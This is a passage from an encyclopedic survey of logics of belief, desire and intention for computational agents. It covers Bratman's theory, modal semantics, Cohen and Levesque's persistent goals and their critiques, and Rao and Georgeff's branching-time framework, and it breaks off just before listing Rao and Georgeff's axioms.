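# Logics of belief, goals and intentions for computational agents

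## Belief, desire and intention, and the logic used to describe them

Logics of belief, goals and intentions are formal languages for describing what an agent takes to be true, what it wants and what it is committed to doing. An agent here is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a warehouse robot or a program that books flights. The languages are usually called BDI logics, after belief, desire and intention. They take their vocabulary from everyday psychology and their account of intention largely from the philosopher Michael Bratman. According to *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), Bratman distinguished the concepts and related them to one another but gave no formal semantics, meaning a mathematical account of when a sentence about an agent's attitudes is true. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque supplied one around 1990,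 and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff supplied a rival at about the same time.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, offered their principles both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. Singh, Rao and Georgeff, in *Formal Methods in DAI* (DAI is distributed artificial intelligence), distinguish two kinds of specification language, one in which the agent itself reasons and one in which a designer reasons about the agent from outside. An agent that has to act in real time needs a language that requires little computation, while a designer needs one rich enough to describe complicated behaviour, and a single language is rarely suitable for both. BDI logics are mostly tools for the designer, and the agent they describe need not reason in logic itself.

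### The attitudes

At a quarter to twelve, a delivery robot in an office building is carrying a parcel for the laboratory. It believes that the laboratory door is open. It wants to be in the laboratory at noon to hand over the parcel, but it also wants to be at its charging dock at noon because its battery is low. The dock is on another floor, so the robot can't do both, and it decides to go to the laboratory.

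The robot's belief about the door is an epistemic attitude because it represents how things are. If the door is shut, the belief is wrong and ought to change. Knowledge is epistemic too, but nobody can know something false. The robot's two wants and the course of action it settles on are motivational attitudes because each favours an outcome or commits the robot to it. If the parcel isn't in the laboratory yet, wanting it there isn't a mistake, and the parcel's position needs to change rather than the want.

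To desire something is to find it good to obtain, and an agent's desires may conflict with each other and with its beliefs. A goal is a desire that the agent has chosen to pursue. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) requires an agent's goals to be consistent with one another and the agent to believe that it can achieve them. So the robot can desire to be in both places at noon without malfunctioning, but it can have only one of them as a goal.

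An intention is a goal or course of action to which the agent is committed. The step from goal to intention is harder to see than the step from desire to goal, because it may become visible only as the robot acts over time. A committed robot plans a route, stops considering trips to the dock and doesn't reconsider its choice at every corner. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that goals and intentions look similar in formal structure, but distinguish them by how each relates to the other attitudes and how each changes.

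### Bratman's account of intention

Many philosophers have tried to explain intention without treating it as a separate state of mind. On the desire-belief model, when someone raises an arm to hail a cab, the intention is just a desire to signal for a cab, a belief that raising an arm will do it, and the right connection between these and the movement. Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), started instead from intentions about the future, and treated them as parts of larger plans that the agent has only partly filled in.

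Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for an agent to have such intentions instead of waiting to decide at the moment of acting. First, deliberation takes time, and the agent may have little of it at that moment. Second, agents need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. For example, a colleague can only meet the robot at the laboratory if the robot has already settled on going there.

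Bratman also points out in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that settling on a plan occasionally means picking one of several conflicting options that look equally attractive, which bears directly on the reduction.

Suppose two robots each want to go to the laboratory as much as to the dock. One has chosen the laboratory and the other is still undecided. They could have the same desires and the same beliefs about the building, but they will behave differently for the next fifteen minutes, so something other than belief and desire must account for the difference.

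Cohen and Levesque took from Bratman three roles that intentions play. First, an agent that intends something has to work out how to achieve it. For example, if Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He would not have to do this if he only wished to be home.

An intention also rules out options that are incompatible with it. Bratman could take the afternoon limousine to the airport, but he has already planned to meet an old friend that afternoon. He therefore rules out the limousine first, then weighs speed against cost only for the remaining options, a cab and a bus. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) connect this to two research traditions. Planning research studied how to find actions that achieve a given goal, while decision theory studied how to weigh a given set of alternatives. They argue that a rational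 agent has to do both.

The filter is based on what Bratman calls strong consistency, the requirement that it be possible to carry out all of one's intentions together in a world where one's beliefs are true. This requirement doesn't apply to desires. If Bratman knows he can't both play basketball and finish a paper today, it isn't irrational for him to want to do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend to do both.

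The remaining role is that the agent tracks whether its attempt has succeeded and is inclined to try again if it hasn't. If the robot finds a trolley blocking the corridor, it registers that the parcel is still undelivered and looks for another way round.

None of this would work if agents dropped their intentions at every new piece of information. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given present beliefs, which suggests that it no longer holds once those beliefs change. Bratman thinks this comparison leaves out the effort of reconsidering. Suppose someone arrives at the theatre and finds the tickets more expensive than expected. Thinking it all through again might even favour the piano concert, but the gain could be too small to justify the effort, particularly if other plans already depend on the theatre. Keeping the intention can then be reasonable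 even though fresh deliberation would have overturned it. But if the agent comes to believe that it cannot do what it intends, it has to reconsider.

The consistency demand also separates intending to do something from trying to do it. In Bratman's example, an ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, each with a target that is hard to hit. The player knows the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but sensibly tries for both because this raises the chance of hitting one. Suppose the player hits target 1 through skill, and so intentionally. If that required an intention to hit target 1, then by symmetry the player must also have intended to hit target 2, and intending both would have been irrational. Since the player was reasonable, Bratman concludes that one can do a thing intentionally without having intended that very thing. An intention operator in a logic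 therefore describes a commitment and is a poor guide to which actions count as intentional.

### Possible worlds and accessibility

A logic of belief, goals and intentions needs a rule for when a sentence such as "the robot believes that the door is open" is true. The usual rule uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. For each world, an accessibility relation picks out the worlds that fit the agent's beliefs there. The agent believes something if it is true in all of those worlds. Separate relations pick out the worlds that fit the agent's goals and the worlds that fit its intentions.

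In symbols, a model M consists of a set of worlds W, an accessibility relation R between them, and a record of which atomic sentences are true at which worlds. The signs ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then". The box operator □ has this truth condition:

M, w ⊨ □φ if and only if M, u ⊨ φ for every world u such that wRu.

The left side means that □φ is true at world w of model M. The operator ◇ abbreviates ¬□¬, so ◇φ is true when φ is true in at least one accessible world. When the relation represents belief, writing Bel instead of □ is clearer.

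Here is a model for the robot, with two atomic sentences: *open* (the laboratory door is open) and *lift* (the lift is working).

| World | *open* | *lift* |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | true | true |
| w₂ | true | false |
| w₃ | false | true |

Let w₃ be the actual world, so the door is really shut. Let w₁ and w₂ be the worlds accessible from each of the three worlds. Bel *open* is true at w₃ because *open* is true at both worlds accessible from w₃. The robot mistakenly believes that the door is open.

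The lift works at w₁ but not at w₂, so Bel *lift* and Bel ¬*lift* are both false at w₃. The robot has no opinion about whether the lift works. The position of the negation sign distinguishes believing that something is false (Bel ¬*lift*) from not believing that it is true (¬Bel *lift*).

### Axioms for belief and knowledge

Conditions on the accessibility relation correspond to general principles about the attitude. Logicians know the standard ones by single letters and numbers.

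| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on the relation | Usual for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | An agent that believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, believes ψ | None | Belief and knowledge |
| D | □φ → ¬□¬φ | An agent that believes φ does not also believe its negation | Serial: every world has at least one accessible world | Belief and knowledge |
| T | □φ → φ | What the agent knows is true | Reflexive: every world is accessible from itself | Knowledge only |
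| 4 | □φ → □□φ | An agent that believes φ believes that it believes φ | Transitive: what is accessible in two steps is accessible in one | Belief and knowledge |
| 5 | ¬□φ → □¬□φ | An agent that does not believe φ believes that it does not | Euclidean: any two worlds accessible from one world are accessible from each other | Belief and knowledge |

The usual logic of belief, KD45, is named after its axioms. Adding T gives S5, the usual logic of knowledge, and makes D redundant. The relation in the robot's model is serial, transitive and Euclidean, as KD45 requires. It isn't reflexive, because w₃ is not accessible from itself, and this is why the robot can be wrong about the door.

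*Formal Methods in DAI* lists the belief relation as serial, symmetric and Euclidean, whereas Meyer and colleagues have serial, transitive and Euclidean. "Symmetric" must be a slip. If a relation is serial and symmetric, each world w leads to some world u, and u leads back to w. If the relation is also Euclidean, it follows that every world w is accessible from itself. Axiom T would then hold, and no agent could have a false belief.

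Axiom 5 already requires a lot of a limited agent, but a more serious difficulty, the problem of logical omniscience, starts with K. A logical truth is true in every world, including every accessible one, so the agent believes it. By K, the agent also believes whatever follows from its beliefs. Suppose the robot believes all the facts about the building and the delivery times for two hundred parcels. According to the semantics, it also believes the correct answer to whether any schedule meets every deadline, even though computing that answer might take longer than the working day.

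One can defend the semantics by reading Bel φ as "φ follows from the agent's information" instead of "the agent has worked out that φ". That reading is useful, but it doesn't describe what a program has in memory. The obvious remedy is to represent beliefs as sentences that the agent stores. Singh and colleagues note that such approaches avoid omniscience, but that the versions they considered gave no natural support for inferences from one attitude to another.

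The box rule also causes a problem for desire. Suppose that the worlds accessible by desire are those where the robot gets everything it desires, and that it desires to be in the laboratory at noon and also desires to be at the dock at noon. No world has it in both places, so no world is accessible. But a box formula is true whenever no accessible world makes it false, so the robot would now desire everything, including that the building burn down. Making the relation serial prevents this but rules out conflicting desires altogether. Singh and colleagues accept this restriction and call it "a great simplification". It is one reason why BDI logics often have an operator for goals instead of desires, even though the D stands for desire.

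### Time

Intentions concern the future, so the language also needs temporal operators. These are evaluated along a path, which is a sequence of moments running forward from the present one.

- Xφ ("next φ") is true if φ holds at the next moment.
- Fφ ("eventually φ") is true if φ holds now or at some later moment.
- Gφ ("always φ") is true if φ holds now and at every later moment; it is equivalent to ¬F¬φ.
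- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true if ψ holds now or at some later moment, and φ holds at every moment before that.

F *delivered* requires that the parcel arrive sooner or later, and G ¬*collision* requires that the robot never hit anything. *carrying* U *delivered* requires the robot to hold on to the parcel until it has delivered it. Authors define U differently. Rao and Georgeff use a weak "until", which is also true if the first condition holds forever, so a robot that carries the parcel forever without delivering it satisfies the requirement.

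In linear time, which Cohen and Levesque use in their logic, each world has a single future. In branching time, a moment can have several futures, so the language needs operators to specify which ones a formula describes. Aφ means that φ holds on every path from the present moment, and Eφ means that it holds on at least one. Rao and Georgeff call these operators "inevitable" and "optional". When the robot is at a junction between the laboratory and the lift to the dock, EF *delivered* is true, but AF *delivered* may be false, because there is a path on which the robot goes to the dock and never returns.

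Rao and Georgeff represent each possible world as a tree of futures, which separates what an agent doesn't know from what it can choose. The robot doesn't know whether the lift works, so the lift works in some of the trees that fit its beliefs and not in others. Each of those trees has a branch for turning left and a branch for turning right, because the robot can choose either.

### One language for all the attitudes

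One could write a logic of belief, a logic of intention and a logic of time, and study them separately. But the claims that people care about mix them. A designer may want an assurance that the robot never intends what it believes impossible. With Int φ for "the agent intends that φ come about", the requirement is:

AG(Int φ → ¬Bel ¬EFφ)

On every path and at every moment, if the agent intends φ, then it does not believe that φ is unreachable. This condition formalizes Bratman's limit on the stability of intention. It combines operators for paths, time, intention and belief, so a logic with only one of them cannot express it.

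Singh and colleagues give another mixed case, an agent who desires to win the lottery and intends to buy a ticket, but does not believe he will ever win. They write it as DesAF*win* ∧ IntEF*buy* ∧ ¬BelAF*win*. This is an ordinary state of mind, and a good logic should allow it.

Putting the operators into one language also means interpreting them over the same worlds, so a condition linking two accessibility relations yields a principle linking two attitudes. Suppose that at every moment at least one of the worlds the agent has committed itself to also fits its beliefs. If the agent intends φ, then φ comes about in all the worlds it has committed itself to, including the one that fits its beliefs. That world therefore contains a path to φ, so the agent does not believe φ is impossible. Researchers disagree about how tightly to link the relations, since too strong a link can force an agent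 to intend things it merely expects.

Model checking is the problem of determining whether a formula in such a language is true in a particular model, as in the calculation about the laboratory door. Satisfiability is a different problem, that of determining whether the formula is true somewhere in at least one model the logic allows.

The designer wants to exclude the combination Int φ ∧ Bel ¬EFφ. If it is unsatisfiable, the logic excludes it for every agent it can describe, and there is nothing left to check. If it is satisfiable, some possible agents are irrational in this way, so the designer has to build a model of this robot and check whether the combination is true at any state the robot can reach. The designer should also check that a list of requirements is satisfiable before anyone starts building, because no robot will meet the requirements if no model makes them all true together.

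## Intention defined as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque's logic has no basic operator for intention. In it, an agent intends something when it has chosen it and sticks to the choice in a particular way. The title of their 1987 conference paper, *Intention = Choice + Commitment*, summarizes this idea, and they published the full theory in 1990. According to Wooldridge and Jennings (1994), Cohen and Levesque needed the theory as groundwork for a theory of speech acts, such as requesting and informing.

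Desires play little part in Cohen and Levesque's reduction of intention, although Meyer and colleagues find it surprising because Bratman had argued so strongly that intentions don't reduce to desires. Cohen and Levesque start from what the agent has chosen, which already distinguishes the robot that has settled on the laboratory from the otherwise identical robot that is undecided. They still have to define how long a choice must last and how the agent's own action comes into it.

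### Histories, beliefs and choices

A possible world in this logic is a single history, with one event for each integer. A formula is true or false at a particular time in a particular history. For an agent x, the four primitive operators are:

- HAPPENS a: the action a occurs next.
- DONE a: the action a has just occurred.
- BEL x φ: φ is true now in every history that fits x's beliefs.
- GOAL x φ: φ is true now in every history that x has chosen.

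An x after HAPPENS or DONE means that x is the one acting. The expression a; b stands for a followed by b, and φ? is a test, which takes no time and succeeds only if φ is true. So DONE (φ?; a) is true if a has just occurred and φ held when it began. Fφ ("eventually φ") now abbreviates "for some sequence of events e, HAPPENS (e; φ?)". LATER φ abbreviates ¬φ ∧ Fφ, which means that φ is false now but will be true.

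Belief obeys KD45. There must be at least one chosen history, and Cohen and Levesque's realism constraint requires every chosen history to fit the agent's beliefs. An agent therefore can't choose what it believes impossible and must "choose" whatever it believes inevitable. If the robot is certain that the sun will set, the sun sets in every history it can choose, so GOAL x (F *sunset*) is true. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) uses CHOOSE instead of GOAL, which is a slightly better name but still inaccurate for inevitable events such as the sunset.

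### Goals that persist

The first definition is of an achievement goal:

A-GOAL x φ = (GOAL x LATER φ) ∧ (BEL x ¬φ)

The agent believes that φ is false and has chosen histories in which φ becomes true. The belief clause excludes conditions the agent thinks already hold. The definition uses LATER because the chosen histories must be consistent with the agent's beliefs, so φ must be false in them at present.

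A persistent goal adds a rule about giving up:

P-GOAL x φ = (A-GOAL x φ) ∧ BEFORE((BEL x φ) ∨ (BEL x G¬φ), ¬(GOAL x LATER φ))

BEFORE(α, β) means that β doesn't become true unless α has become true by then. So the agent doesn't abandon its choice until it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true. The realism constraint implies the converse, that the agent must abandon its choice once it believes either of these. If it believes φ is true, it has no history left to choose in which φ is still to come, and if it believes φ will never be true, it has no history left to choose in which φ occurs.

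Here is the robot with the persistent goal *delivered*.

| Time | Event | What the robot believes | GOAL x LATER *delivered* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:45 | It decides to deliver the parcel | Not delivered, but possible | Becomes true |
| 11:50 | A trolley blocks the corridor | Not delivered, but possible | Stays true |
| 11:53 | It tries the rear corridor | Not delivered, but possible | Stays true |
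| 11:58 | It hands over the parcel | Delivered | Becomes false |

If a burst pipe had destroyed the parcel at 11:53 and the robot had noticed, it would have believed G¬*delivered* and dropped the goal then. Dropping the goal depends on what the robot believes, so it would also drop the goal if it mistook the storeroom for the laboratory and left the parcel there.

To drop the goal as achieved, the agent has to believe that φ is already true, not just that it will be. Drew McDermott's story of Little Nell illustrates the difference. Nell is tied to a railway track and Dudley intends to save her. He is confident that he will succeed, so he concludes that she will be safe and doesn't need saving. He drops the intention and the train arrives. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, Dudley would keep the intention because he doesn't yet believe that Nell is safe. Creel (2005), in a thesis also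 titled *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, encoded the story for a rule-based agent.

Sometimes an agent should give up a goal that is neither achieved nor impossible. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, a student comes back to the dormitory late at night without a key and plans to climb the wall. Another student then arrives and opens the door. The first student still hasn't climbed the wall and still could, but there is no longer any reason to. Cohen and Levesque's more general definition makes a persistent goal relative to a further condition ψ:

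(A-GOAL x φ) ∧ BEFORE((BEL x φ) ∨ (BEL x G¬φ) ∨ ψ, ¬(GOAL x LATER φ))

The condition ψ should be a belief, because if the second student opens the door while the first is round the corner, the open door doesn't help the first until they know about it. So for a goal adopted for reason q, the natural choice of ψ is BEL x ¬q. Unlike the other two beliefs, this one permits the agent to stop but doesn't require it to, since the realism constraint still allows the agent to climb the wall.

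An agent's reason q can also concern someone else's intentions. The robot might carry a parcel only as long as it believes that a technician intends to use the contents. Cohen and Levesque offered this as a preliminary account of commitments between agents. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) then defined joint commitment for teams.

### Adding the agent's own action

A persistent goal isn't yet an intention. At midday the robot believes that the sun hasn't set and that it will, so it has an achievement goal that the sun set. If it keeps expecting the sunset until it sees it, the goal is even persistent. Cohen and Levesque therefore require an intention to concern something the agent does. To intend an action a is:

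INTEND₁ x a = P-GOAL x (DONE x ((BEL x HAPPENS a)?; a))

The agent is committed to having done the action a immediately after believing that it was about to do a. Suppose a robot intends to close a door, then accidentally backs into it and shuts it. The robot has closed the door, but it didn't believe beforehand that it was about to, so it hasn't done what it was committed to.

To intend that a state φ come about is more complicated, because the agent may not know yet how it will do it:

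INTEND₂ x φ = P-GOAL x ∃e DONE x ([(BEL x ∃e′ HAPPENS x (e′; φ?)) ∧ ¬(GOAL x ¬HAPPENS x (e; φ?))]?; e; φ?)

Here e is the sequence of events by which the agent actually reaches φ. Just before e, the agent must believe that it is about to do something, e′, that will end with φ. It must also not have chosen against reaching φ through e. For example, suppose the robot is about to hand over the parcel when it crashes into a trolley, and the parcel flies through the laboratory door. The robot believed it was about to deliver the parcel, but its chosen histories contained no crash, so this delivery doesn't fulfil its intention.

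### How much of Bratman's account follows

Cohen and Levesque claim that these definitions account for Bratman's three roles, and the claim holds up well for the filter on options. Suppose that the robot intends to be in the laboratory at noon and someone asks it to be at the dock at noon. It believes that it can't do both, so no history that fits its beliefs contains both, and neither does any history it has chosen. This alone would still allow the robot to give up the laboratory and go to the dock. But its goal of being in the laboratory is persistent, and it believes neither that it has achieved the goal nor that the goal is impossible, so it has to keep the goal and turn down the request.

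Tracking success follows only in part from the definition of a persistent goal. After the trolley blocks the corridor, the robot believes that it hasn't delivered the parcel and doesn't believe that delivery is impossible, so by the BEFORE clause it still has the goal. To try again, it has to choose a new action, and the definition doesn't guarantee that it will.

The same gap affects the search for means. In every history the robot has chosen, it at some point believes that it is about to do something that gets the parcel delivered. It has therefore chosen histories in which it finds a way, but the definition doesn't require it to look for one. A robot that stands in the corridor all morning with its choice unchanged satisfies the definition. Meyer and colleagues also point out that the logic has no account of how intentions become more specific, as when someone who intends to visit Paris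 decides to go by train and later decides to take a taxi to the station.

Wooldridge and Jennings list further properties that Cohen and Levesque wanted. One is that agents don't believe they will fail to do what they intend. The realism constraint guarantees this, because the agent succeeds in at least one history that fits its beliefs. Another is that agents need not intend every side effect they expect, but this claim needs much more scrutiny.

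### Success without action

Cohen and Levesque prove a theorem, *From persistence to eventualities*, that appears to link having a goal to achieving it. Suppose that an agent x has a persistent goal φ, is never wrong when it believes φ, and doesn't come to believe φ impossible before dropping the goal. Suppose also that no agent keeps a goal forever, an assumption called *No infinite persistence*. Then φ comes about. Since x drops the goal at some point, and the goal is persistent, x must by then believe either φ or that φ is impossible. By assumption it doesn't believe φ impossible, so it believes φ, and that belief is correct.

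Munindar Singh objected that this result does not require the agent to act. Let φ be snow in July. If the robot has a persistent goal that it snow in July, can correctly recognize snow, and does not come to believe that it will never snow in July before dropping the goal, then it will snow, even if the robot stays at its dock the whole time.

The theorem is valid, so the problem must lie in an assumption. In a history without snow, a robot that never came to believe snow was impossible and never mistook anything else for it would keep the goal forever. The assumption of *no infinite persistence* excludes that history from the logic. Singh, in *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, considers this backwards, since an agent may well drop its goals eventually, but a change in its mind can't make anything happen in the world. "Fanaticism is no cure for incompetence", he writes. His own success theorem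 requires the agent to know how to achieve what it intends and to act on that knowledge, because even a swimmer who intends to cross a river won't get across by walking away from it.

### The appeal to expectation

Creel and colleagues discuss two more of Singh's problems, which concern intended actions. Suppose that the robot presses a bell, believing that it is about to, and then wants to press it again. Under the definition, it can intend to press the bell only if it believes that it has not just pressed it in this way. The robot knows that it has, so it cannot intend to press the bell again, and in general no agent can intend the same action twice in a row.

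The remaining problem arises when an agent has two things to do. The robot intends to deliver the parcel and to collect the post, each of which takes two steps. If it works out the order as it goes along, it may alternate between the two tasks. At the start, it then doesn't believe that it is about to perform the whole sequence of steps it ends up performing. INTEND₁ requires that belief, so the robot doesn't fulfil its intention even though it delivers the parcel.

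The repair that Creel and colleagues propose is that an agent intends an action for the sake of an expected outcome. A lumberjack who swings the axe twice wants a deeper cut the second time, and someone who rings an alarm again wants to warn whoever is within earshot now. The language doesn't allow "there is a formula such that", so they represent outcomes by sets of histories. A new test, s¿, succeeds if the current history belongs to the set s. This gives a weak and a strong sense of intending an action:

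- Weak: ∃s P-GOAL x (DONE x (a; s¿))
- Strong: ∃s [P-GOAL x (DONE x (a; s¿)) ∧ BEL x HAPPENS x (a; s¿)]

An agent with a weak intention is committed to doing an action a with some outcome. One with a strong intention also believes it is about to do so. Intending a state has matching definitions. The robot can have weak intentions to deliver the parcel and collect the post without knowing how to fit them together, and it needs a strong intention only when it acts. This deals with the problem of several intentions quite well.

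This approach doesn't handle repeated actions, at least as Creel and colleagues state the truth condition for s¿. The condition refers to the history but not to the time. After the first press, the robot believes that it has just pressed the bell, so this is true in every history it can choose. If such a history belongs to s, it belongs to s at every time, including the present. The robot therefore counts as having already pressed the bell with outcome s, and an outcome it already has can't be a persistent goal. The idea itself looks sound, and it would work if s were a set of moments within histories, because the first press could then fall outside s and the second inside it.

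Creel and colleagues add the assumption of *No infinite deferral* to rule out success without action. Under this assumption, an agent with a persistent goal eventually forms a strong intention to achieve it, unless it comes to believe that the goal is impossible before dropping it. If the agent forms this intention and is never wrong about what it is about to bring about, it succeeds. They keep *No infinite persistence*, so the original theorem still holds, but the robot with the goal of snow must now at some point believe that it is about to make it snow. They still assume that action follows commitment, but this is a better assumption because a designer can build a robot that stops putting things off.

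### How stubborn a committed agent may be

Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, criticizes the rule for when an agent may give up a persistent goal. In his example, Joe intends to go to Mars, then realizes that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. He hasn't been to Mars and doesn't believe that going is impossible, so under the rule he can't give up the goal. Making the goal relative to his reason for going may not help, because he may still have that reason, such as wanting to go down in history as a pioneer of space travel.

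The obvious reply is that ψ can be anything, including Joe's belief that the trip is no longer worth the trouble. Singh thinks this makes commitment empty, because an agent that keeps an intention only while it believes doing so is worthwhile has to check its interests at every moment. Its earlier decision then saves it no work.

Singh's objection stands even though ψ only permits the agent to stop, and doesn't require it to keep checking whether it should. In this logic, belief is closed under logical consequence. If Joe believes the relevant facts about costs and benefits, he also believes whatever follows from them about whether to carry on, so he can't put off the calculation.

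Singh instead lets commitment come in degrees. He takes "x is committed to φ to level c" as primitive, and x intends φ if c is greater than zero. The level should equal the utility the agent expects from the intention when it adopts it. The agent then reconsiders only when it has put in effort well above that level, or has tried every means it knows of that is safe enough and takes little enough effort. For example, someone committed to being at the airport at six will try for a second taxi, walk to a better spot or rent a car, but ought not to hijack a bus.

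### What the definitions misclassify

Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, argue that the action clause fails in its purpose of keeping events like the sunset from counting as intentions. The clause requires the outcome to come after the agent's action but doesn't require the action to cause it. Suppose someone eats breakfast immediately before sunrise. The sun is up after they eat, so under this definition they intend the sun to rise.

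They repair the definition by adding that the agent believes the others, nature included, won't bring φ about without the agent. This handles the sunrise case but seems to exclude too much. Suppose two guards see a fire, and each is certain that the other will set off the alarm. Both can still run for the button intending to set off the alarm, but under the repaired definition neither has that intention.

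In other cases the definition is too strict. An agent without arms may intend that a door be open and ask somebody to open it, but its own action doesn't open the door. Meyer and colleagues report a fix by Sadek and Bretier that only requires φ to hold at some time after the agent's action. Sadek and Bretier also considered a stronger commitment to every action that the agent believes would lead to φ. Under that version, someone who intends to go to Paris is committed to stealing a car if there is a train strike and no other way to get there.

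Herzig and Longin object to the achievement goal itself. A general sends a message, believes that it hasn't arrived yet, and believes that he will never find out whether it arrives. According to Cohen and Levesque, he can have the goal that it arrive, although he could never believe that he had achieved it. Herzig and Longin replace the definition with:

(GOAL x F BEL x φ) ∧ ¬(BEL x φ)

The agent's goal is now to come to believe φ, and it only has to lack the belief that φ is already true. The weaker belief condition is clearly an improvement, since a robot that isn't sure whether it locked a door can have the goal of locking it. Making the goal a future belief is more doubtful. People plant oaks for their grandchildren, knowing that they won't live to see the trees fully grown, and it would be odd to deny that fully grown oaks are their goal.

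### Persistence in dynamic logic

Cohen and Levesque's logic is hard to work with, in part because it quantifies over sequences of events. Herzig and colleagues rebuilt it in propositional dynamic logic, where each action has its own operator for what is true after it. In the version that Meyer and colleagues present, each world has at most one successor. Several agents may act at once, but their actions have to lead to the same next world. A persistent goal becomes:

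(A-GOAL x φ) ∧ ((A-GOAL x φ) U ((BEL x φ) ∨ (BEL x G¬φ)))

This version is not quite equivalent to the original, because it requires the whole achievement goal to last, including the belief that φ is false. A robot that becomes unsure whether it has delivered the parcel therefore never had the persistent goal of delivering it, whereas the original definition allows for a period of doubt.

In both versions, whether an agent currently has a persistent goal depends on what happens later. If two robots are in the same internal state at 11:45 and a software fault wipes one robot's goals at 11:55, then by definition that robot had no persistent goal at 11:45 of delivering the parcel, while the other did. Meyer and colleagues say that suitable constraints on belief and choice make agents aware of their persistent goals and intentions, but this doesn't follow, because a robot might expect a wipe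 that never comes and so have the persistent goal without believing that it does.

Herzig and Lorini derive persistence instead of putting it into the definition. Their main principle is *no forgetting*. If φ holds after event a in every history the agent has chosen, and a occurs in at least one of them, then the agent chooses φ once a has happened. Suppose the agent has chosen to believe φ eventually and doesn't believe it yet. Whatever event comes next, the agent believes φ right after it or later in the chosen histories. By *no forgetting*, the agent still chooses this after the event, so it either believes φ by then or still has the goal.

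An intention is then an achievement goal together with the belief that others won't bring φ about, and both depend only on the agent's present state. Herzig and Lorini also no longer need the unspecified condition ψ. An agent reconsiders only after an event that occurs in none of its chosen histories, and its own actions always occur in at least one. Joe is still no better off, however, because if his chosen histories include the training, he keeps his intention to go to Mars throughout it.

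## Intention as a separate attitude in branching time

Cohen and Levesque's definition makes a robot's present intentions depend on its future, so a software fault at 11:55 can affect what the robot intends at 11:45. Rao and Georgeff avoid this by treating intention as a separate attitude. Their operators BEL, GOAL and INTEND are all primitive, and each has its own accessibility relation. What the robot intends at 11:45 depends only on which worlds are accessible by intention at 11:45. A designer adds a separate axiom to specify how long the robot keeps an intention, so two robots can have the same intention even if one gives up easily and the other never does.

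### Situations, paths and events

Each possible world is a tree of futures, and a situation is a moment in a particular world. Some formulas, such as *delivered*, are true or false in a situation, while others, such as F *delivered*, are true or false along a path. Putting *optional* (E) or *inevitable* (A) in front of a formula about paths turns it into one about situations.

A step from one moment to the next can carry the label of an event and record whether the event succeeded or failed. The formula succeeded(e) is true if e has just succeeded, failed(e) if e has just failed, and done(e) in either case. The formula does(e) means that e happens next on every path, whether or not it succeeds.

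Failing at something is different from not trying it. In Rao and Georgeff's example, a thief who tries to rob a bank and fails is in a different position from one who succeeds and from one who never tries. Likewise, a robot that drops a parcel while handing it over has to make a new plan, and it can't go back to the moment before. The distinction also allows an agent to act on its intentions without a guarantee of success.

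### Worlds and branches in a decision tree

Rao and Georgeff compare their models with decision trees to explain why multiple worlds represent an agent's uncertainty and branches represent its choices. A decision tree has decision nodes, where the agent picks an action; chance nodes, where something outside its control is settled; and terminal nodes, which give the payoffs.

Rao and Georgeff's *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, also from 1991, turned the comparison into a procedure. For each state that can follow a chance node, the procedure makes a copy of the tree in which that state obtains and the chance node is gone. It repeats this until the trees contain only decisions, and each of these trees becomes a possible world. The procedure attaches the probabilities to the worlds and the payoffs to the paths inside them.

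In their example, Phil is a member of the House of Representatives. Keeping his seat is worth 200 to him, and he is sure to keep it if he stands again. He could stand for the Senate instead, where winning is worth 300 and losing is worth 100. He can also commission an opinion poll before deciding. Phil doesn't know whether the poll would favour the move or whether he would win, so he considers four worlds possible, one for each combination. The worlds where the poll favours the move have a total probability of 0.42. All four worlds have branches for whether he takes the poll and which seat he stands for, because those choices are his. They also have a branch for retiring, but his goal worlds don't, because he isn't seriously considering it.

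What Phil intends depends on how he deliberates. If he maximizes the worst payoff, he intends to stand for the House, since its worst payoff is 200 and the Senate's is 100. If he maximizes the expected payoff, the Senate is the better choice exactly when his chance of winning it is above one half. In the example, his chance is above one half after a favourable poll but not after an unfavourable one. He therefore intends to take the poll, then stand for the Senate if it is favourable and for the House if it isn't.

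In one of the four worlds, the poll is unfavourable but Phil would have won the Senate seat anyway. Even there, he intends to stand for the House. He can't choose the best path in each world, because he doesn't know which world he is in.

The match with decision trees isn't perfect, because time also branches between the success and failure of the same event. The agent chooses whether to attempt the event, but the environment determines whether it succeeds.

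### Goals and intentions as pruned trees

The truth condition for intention is the usual one, with a time added:

w, t ⊨ INTEND(φ) if and only if w′, t ⊨ φ for every world w′ in I(w, t).

Here I(w, t) is the set of worlds accessible by intention from w at time t. The conditions for BEL and GOAL are the same, with B(w, t) and G(w, t) in place of I(w, t). Since these sets depend on t, the agent's attitudes can change over time. Belief obeys KD45, whereas goals and intentions obey only K and D. An agent in this logic also intends every logical truth. Rao and Georgeff recognize this as a form of logical omniscience and accept it to keep a standard semantics.

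What connects the three attitudes is the sub-world relation. A world w″ is a sub-world of w′, written w″ ⊑ w′, if one can get w″ by pruning w′. Pruning removes moments and branches but leaves everything else at the remaining moments as it was, including the facts, the events and the accessible worlds. Rao and Georgeff require every belief world to have a goal world as a sub-world:

For every w′ in B(w, t) there is a w″ in G(w, t) such that w″ ⊑ w′.

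They also require every goal world to have an intention world as a sub-world. Suppose that in each world the robot considers possible, it can go to the dock, or to the laboratory by either the main or the rear corridor. The matching goal world has no branch to the dock, and the matching intention world has only the branch through the main corridor.

The requirement allows goal worlds that aren't sub-worlds of any belief world. Rao and Georgeff use these worlds to let an agent believe that a visit to the dentist will hurt without intending the pain.

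### Axioms that link the attitudes

Rao and Georgeff propose eight axioms. In the first two, α stands for a restricted class of formulas.

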